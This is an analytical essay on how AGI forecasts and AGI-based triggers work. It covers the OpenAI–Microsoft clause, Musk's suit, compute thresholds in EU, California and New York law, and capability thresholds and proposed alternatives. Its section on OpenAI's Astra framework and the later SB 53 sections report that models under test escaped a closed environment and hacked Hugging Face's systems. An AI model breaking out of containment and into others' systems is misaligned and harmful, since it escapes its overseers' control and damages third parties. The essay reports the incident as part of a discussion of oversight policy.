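AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It marked as wrong the predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so it is bound to find exaggeration. The medal prediction was also the easiest to grade, while grading the workforce prediction depends on how one defines an employee.

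### What replaces the AGI question

Forecasters increasingly define milestones by a choice that a company would make. Under the AI Futures Project's definition, for example, a leading developer has an "Automated Coder" when it would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This avoids listing every skill a programmer needs, but the choice is hypothetical, so outsiders can't observe it. It is also hard to connect to test results. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they don't know what METR time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

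Questions that name a specific event, as Helen Toner recommended, are closer to what policymakers need than "When will we have AGI?", but their answers are hard to compare with older ones. AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical from year to year for this reason, according to its *FAQ*. Its definitions are awkward, but because they hardly changed, we know that researchers' expectations moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

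When a forecast switches milestones, readers can miss how much the forecaster's view has changed. In April 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November the headline was that automated researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Replacing researchers is harder than replacing programmers, so the forecast had moved by more than the roughly one year a casual reader might infer from the dates. Lifland and colleagues prevented this misreading by also giving Kokotajlo's earlier estimate for automated researchers.

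People can misread even a single date. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, not their median. For example, someone might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, a smaller chance in every other year, and a 50% chance of arriving after 2030. That makes 2027 the most likely year, but the person still thinks AGI will probably arrive later.

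One remedy is to ask the old and new questions side by side for a few years, as statisticians often do when they revise a price index. This used to be expensive because good forecasters are scarce, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Someone could give one such system Metaculus' criteria from 2020, AI Impacts' two definitions and the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone on the same day. Any difference between the forecast dates would come from the wording, not the forecaster. Alexander warns that nobody yet knows how well these systems do on less traditional questions, and there are few past cases on which to check a forecast about the end of human work.

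## Contracts, laws and safety rules that need a trigger

A poor definition of AGI gives a forecaster a misleading date and can cost one side of a contract billions of dollars. Contracts, laws and safety policies often include a trigger, a condition that brings a duty or right into force when it is met. The best-known trigger based on AGI was in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft from 2019 until April 2026.

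### A licence that stopped at AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it needed a lot of money for computing power but didn't want to become a product company. It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner (announcement quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft's commercial rights would therefore stop at AGI. This fitted OpenAI's charter, which committed the company to making AGI benefit all of humanity, something it could hardly do if it had already sold AGI to one investor.

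The clause gave the two companies opposite interests. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft worried that it would declare this too early. By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and a declaration could have cut it off from OpenAI's next models just as they became most valuable. OpenAI would have been free to sell those models to anyone or withhold them. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by finance columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI pays its investors the capped return they agreed to, says "bye" and goes back to running itself for humanity's benefit.

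Declaring AGI would have been risky for OpenAI too, because the company depended on Microsoft's data centres and Microsoft would probably have gone to court over a definition as loose as the charter's. The clause was therefore more useful to OpenAI as a threat in negotiations than as something to invoke.

### Musk's claim about GPT-4

Elon Musk, who was not a party to the agreement, also tried to use the clause. Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI in a California state court, asking among other things for a ruling that GPT-4 was already AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. His complaint cited GPT-4's exam results, such as a 90th-percentile score on the bar exam, and quoted Microsoft researchers who had seen "sparks" of AGI in the model. Musk argued that OpenAI's board, whose job was to decide when AGI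 had arrived, had grown too close to Microsoft to judge fairly.

Being able to announce AGI helped OpenAI in its dealings with Microsoft, but to defeat Musk it now needed to show that AGI had not arrived. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that GPT-4 was not AGI, noting how little of the economy's work it did compared with people. GPT-4's later score of 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale supported his claim.

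Microsoft's researchers published a scientific opinion, and Musk's lawyers used it as evidence against Microsoft's property rights. Researchers whose opinions can be used against their employer in this way have a reason to keep quiet about what they think of a model.

Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, so the court never ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. He sued again in federal court that August, mainly over OpenAI's turn from a charity into a business.

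### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed in 2023 on a more concrete test. AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the companies added this test to a definition much like the charter's, so a system would have to meet both.

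The change helped Microsoft. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so it could no longer escape the licence just by announcing that its newest model was highly capable.

The profit test suited an agreement between two companies about who would get paid, because accountants can count profits. It makes no sense as a definition of intelligence. Saudi Aramco made more than $100 billion in 2023, mostly by selling oil, while a brilliant machine would make nothing if its owner gave it away. Even as a contract term, the test left room for dispute, because systems needed only the *ability* to generate the money. OpenAI could have presented an optimistic sales forecast as proof.

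The contract was never public, and the reports about it are not fully consistent. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever technology OpenAI developed by 2030 in any case. If so, Microsoft would have lost less from OpenAI declaring AGI than the 2019 wording suggests.

### From a panel to fixed dates

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms as part of its conversion into a public benefit corporation, in which Microsoft took a stake of about 27%. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The announcement did not include the panel's members or the definition they would use.

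| Date | Who could decide that AGI had arrived | What the decision would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI |
| 2023 (reported in December 2024) | OpenAI, if its systems could also generate about $100 billion in profits | Much the same, though one report gave Microsoft access until 2030 regardless |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify the claim | Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to research methods |
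| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

Microsoft had much less to lose from a declaration of AGI under the October terms. It kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

A great deal of money still depended on the panel, because OpenAI had to share its revenue with Microsoft until the experts verified AGI. If OpenAI earned $40 billion a year, for example, and paid Microsoft 20% of it, verification one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $8 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount. Both companies would have had good reason to lobby the panel over a question that has divided philosophers and computer scientists for years.

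One term, however, gave Microsoft a reason to want AGI declared. Microsoft could now pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so, it had to keep its models under a limit on computing power until AGI was declared. The limit was far above the size of the leading systems of the time, so it probably would not have mattered for a while.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and their process for confirming it had not changed, but they dropped both two months later. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, it pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in force.

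Microsoft gave up its exclusivity, and OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments early. In return, they replaced a condition that nobody knew how to check with two dates and a sum of money.

Greg Brockman's remark welcoming reporters to the AGI era that September therefore had no effect on the published terms. A year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to ask whether OpenAI's president had just made a declaration under the contract. The change in terms may be why he felt free to speak, though none of his known statements proves it.

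Such remarks are harder to interpret now that the clause has ended. While it was in force, OpenAI had a strong financial motive to declare AGI, but a false declaration would have meant a lawsuit. Now OpenAI would gain only publicity from a declaration, but it would also risk very little by being wrong.

### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains another commitment that depends on AGI. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

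This condition is more precise than the first Microsoft clause because it includes a probability and a deadline, but it doesn't specify who estimates the probability. If Shane Legg is right that Minimal AGI will probably arrive before 2028, and Google DeepMind is the likely builder, the condition may already be met. OpenAI could reply that Legg's standard is too low, that Google DeepMind is not safety-conscious enough, or that OpenAI is ahead. OpenAI would judge all three points itself, and any one of these replies would let it keep competing.

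The wording also gives OpenAI a reason to declare AGI, because the promise applies only if another project gets close before OpenAI does. If OpenAI has already built AGI, as Brockman personally believes, no rival can build it first and OpenAI has no obligation to help one.

The promise's status is unclear. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that omitted it and gave AGI much less prominence. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. But the charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. OpenAI has not helped a competitor under the promise, and the wording is so loose that it is hard to imagine a court or a rival forcing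 it to.

### What lawmakers use instead

Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York wrote rules for the most advanced AI that don't require anyone to decide whether a system is AGI. They mostly relied on a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

A developer can estimate this number before training begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters in the model (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then multiply by six:

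100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations

200 billion parameters, 30 trillion tokens: 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The first model in the example would fall just below that threshold. The second would exceed it, so its developer would have to notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents.

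A model over the threshold is only presumed to be dangerous, and its developer can argue that it is not. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, based on factors such as test results and the number of users, and can change the threshold without a new law. The Next Web reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to carry out its own evaluations, for example when a developer's documents are inadequate or its scientific panel issues a warning. These powers apply once a model is on the market, so they do not require developers to get approval before release.

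California's 2025 law, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, explain how they applied it to each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

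Lobbying affected where California set these thresholds. The bill's sponsors raised its revenue threshold from the original $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They also removed coverage of models below the compute threshold, independent audits from 2030, and the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. Replacing the term AGI with a numerical threshold does not stop interested parties from trying to change what the law covers, though they have to do so before it passes.

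New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a training cost of more than $100 million. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California's deadline depends on how severe it is, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Illinois has since passed a similar law, described in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

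| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (as first passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Other condition | None; the threshold is a presumption | Revenue over $500 million for the heaviest duties | Training cost over $100 million |
| Models below the threshold | The Commission can add them | Not covered | Covered if distilled from a model above it |

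*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains California's SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in the wrong policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore mainly requires companies to disclose information, which officials can use to write better rules later. This makes a crude trigger easier to defend, since a company that crosses the line by accident has to publish documents rather than shut anything down.

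### Capability thresholds and Astra's "critical" rating

AI companies' own rules mostly use capability thresholds, which are defined by something dangerous that a model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers pick these capabilities in advance and test for them. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, testers can have novices work through a harmless simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without. If 5% succeed alone and 40% succeed with the model, testers can conclude that it helps a great deal without having to decide how intelligent it is.

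OpenAI's framework has two main levels, "high" and "critical", in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, a model is critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has given that rating.

In August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra's skills could reach the critical level, so it slowed the release to do more safety testing, Axios reported. When Astra came out in September, only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. Ordinary business users and paying ChatGPT subscribers got versions that blocked those abilities.

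OpenAI did all this without deciding whether Astra was AGI. If it had decided that Astra was AGI, its staff would still have needed to know which abilities to block. The case supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that an AGI declaration is not actionable, because OpenAI acted on information about hacking.

Enforcement is a weaker point in this case, because OpenAI wrote the standard, tested its own model and decided what to do about the result. The US government reviewed Astra before the release, but under an executive order from June such reviews are voluntary and officials have no power to block a model. OpenAI has also been rewriting its framework since July, when models it was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time, OpenAI had not rated any model critical in cybersecurity, so a model can evidently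 do real damage before its developer decides that it has reached the threshold for safeguards against such damage.

Testing gets harder as models improve. Developers usually show that a model is safe to release by showing that it fails some dangerous task. They can't do this once the model passes the available tests. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with weapons, but it couldn't rule it out, so it applied the stricter safeguards. That seems to be the right way to handle an uncertain result, although it depends on a company being willing to delay or restrict its own product.

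### How a compute threshold wears out

A compute threshold is simpler to check than a dangerous skill, but it becomes less accurate over time, because researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computing. Suppose a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year:

| | Operations needed for the same ability | Over California's line? | Over the EU's line? |
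|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| After 1 year | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| After 2 years | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| After 3 years | 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

In this example, California's law stops covering a model within a year, even though the model is just as capable and dangerous as before.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high and that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent gains. He still thinks computing power is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Companies use a lot of it on experiments, which a limit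 on a single training run doesn't cover.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more, so California's threshold may still cover the models that matter most. But some models that advanced the frontier fell below it, and outsiders overestimated their size until the company corrected them.

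The forum users were more worried about international agreements. Some proposals would let researchers publish improved training methods and would rely on inspectors to watch every large cluster of chips. If frontier models need less computing power than the planners assumed, a secret project could hide in a smaller building.

The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident unregulated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had supported that threshold as a starting point when California passed SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains more efficiently.

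David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had objected to a cutoff of 10^25 operations four days earlier. He argued that it would burden smaller developers and so give the best-funded laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He also noted that the cutoff was about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models.

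Kaplan's disclosure weakens the second point, because some models at the frontier are less than ten times above the proposed line. Sacks's first point is better, because chips get cheaper every year, so a fixed line will catch more and more ordinary models from ordinary companies while missing efficient ones that are dangerous. A revenue condition like California's would protect small firms, and Anthropic's proposal is aimed at large developers. But *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need another law.

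Governor Gavin Newsom had raised much the same worry in 2024. He vetoed an earlier and tougher bill, SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give people a false sense of security. A year later he signed a law that also uses training compute to decide which models it covers.

### When nobody reports a hack

SB 53 also has a trigger for reporting incidents. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California decided that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Much of the law's definition of a critical incident depends on death, injury or a catastrophe, so a model that breaks out of its test environment and into another company's computers can fall outside the definition if nobody gets hurt.

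McCandlish blamed the compute threshold, and he may be right about the models involved. But even with a threshold low enough to cover every OpenAI model, the state would still have had to decide whether a hack that injured no one was a critical incident.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the first one. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The gap was easy to identify after the hack because someone reading the law can point to the words that left the hack out and propose new ones. A rule that applied only to "AGI" would have left everyone arguing about whether the models in the test qualified.

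### Proposals for better triggers

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies use pretraining loss to decide when to slow down. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text in the first stage of training, and researchers often express it as perplexity. A model that always gave the correct next token a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower number. Companies would agree on a level of loss and promise not to go below it until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring what their models do.

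Loss tracks a model's ability more closely than compute does, because a better training method lowers the loss even if the number of operations stays the same. Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures in return, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore obey the limit and still produce a much more dangerous model by expanding the second stage.

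Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three other things: how much of a company's AI research its AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measurements would help people spot an intelligence explosion, but outsiders would have to trust the company's numbers or have people inside who can check them.

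California's government also wants a trigger for that danger. In November it recommended giving the state power to cap recursive self-improvement and to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The press release describes self-improvement as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". As with AGI, a law with that wording would leave room to dispute whether the threshold had been met. A company could have AI do 99% of the design and one engineer approve the result, then argue that the rule didn't apply. A cap based on the share of research that AI does, or on how much faster research has become, would be harder to avoid, though Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research shows that people can disagree about those numbers too.

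Governments can also act on a named model without using a threshold. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns, then lifted the restrictions in June 2026 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Under the June executive order on voluntary reviews, the director of the National Security Agency uses secret benchmarks to decide which models qualify. Because the benchmarks are secret, developers can't easily train for them, but they also can't tell in advance whether a new model will qualify, and the public can't check whether officials treat every company alike.

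### Specific triggers and general ones

A specific trigger works only for dangers that somebody thought to list. Few people would have listed flattery by chatbots, for example. A model that is safe on each item can still be dangerous because it combines several moderate skills, such as writing persuasive emails, finding weak passwords and working for days without help.

A general milestone has no such gaps, at least in principle. It can also get people to act before they agree on the details. OpenAI's founders had no list of dangerous capabilities in 2018, but the idea of AGI was enough to make them promise in writing to help a competitor. Politicians and voters who would never read about zero-day exploits may pay attention to a warning that machines are about to match the human mind.

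Tying money or legal duties to AGI is a problem because it gives the parties a stake in whether the milestone has been reached. OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI under its Microsoft contract and from denying it in Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who ran a rival company, could gain from a ruling that AGI had been achieved. A law that imposed heavy duties on any company that built AGI would give every developer a reason to claim that its system fell just short, and definitions vary enough that each could find one to support the claim.

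Lawmakers can combine the two approaches. Food laws commonly ban particular toxins above set amounts and also forbid shops to sell unsafe food, so an inspector can act on a poison nobody had listed. The EU's rule for AI similarly has a broad category, a numerical threshold that automatically puts most of the relevant models into it, and officials who can add models the threshold doesn't cover. Those officials will face lobbying and will sometimes be wrong. But they don't receive a share of OpenAI's revenue for deciding one way, and companies can challenge their decisions in court.
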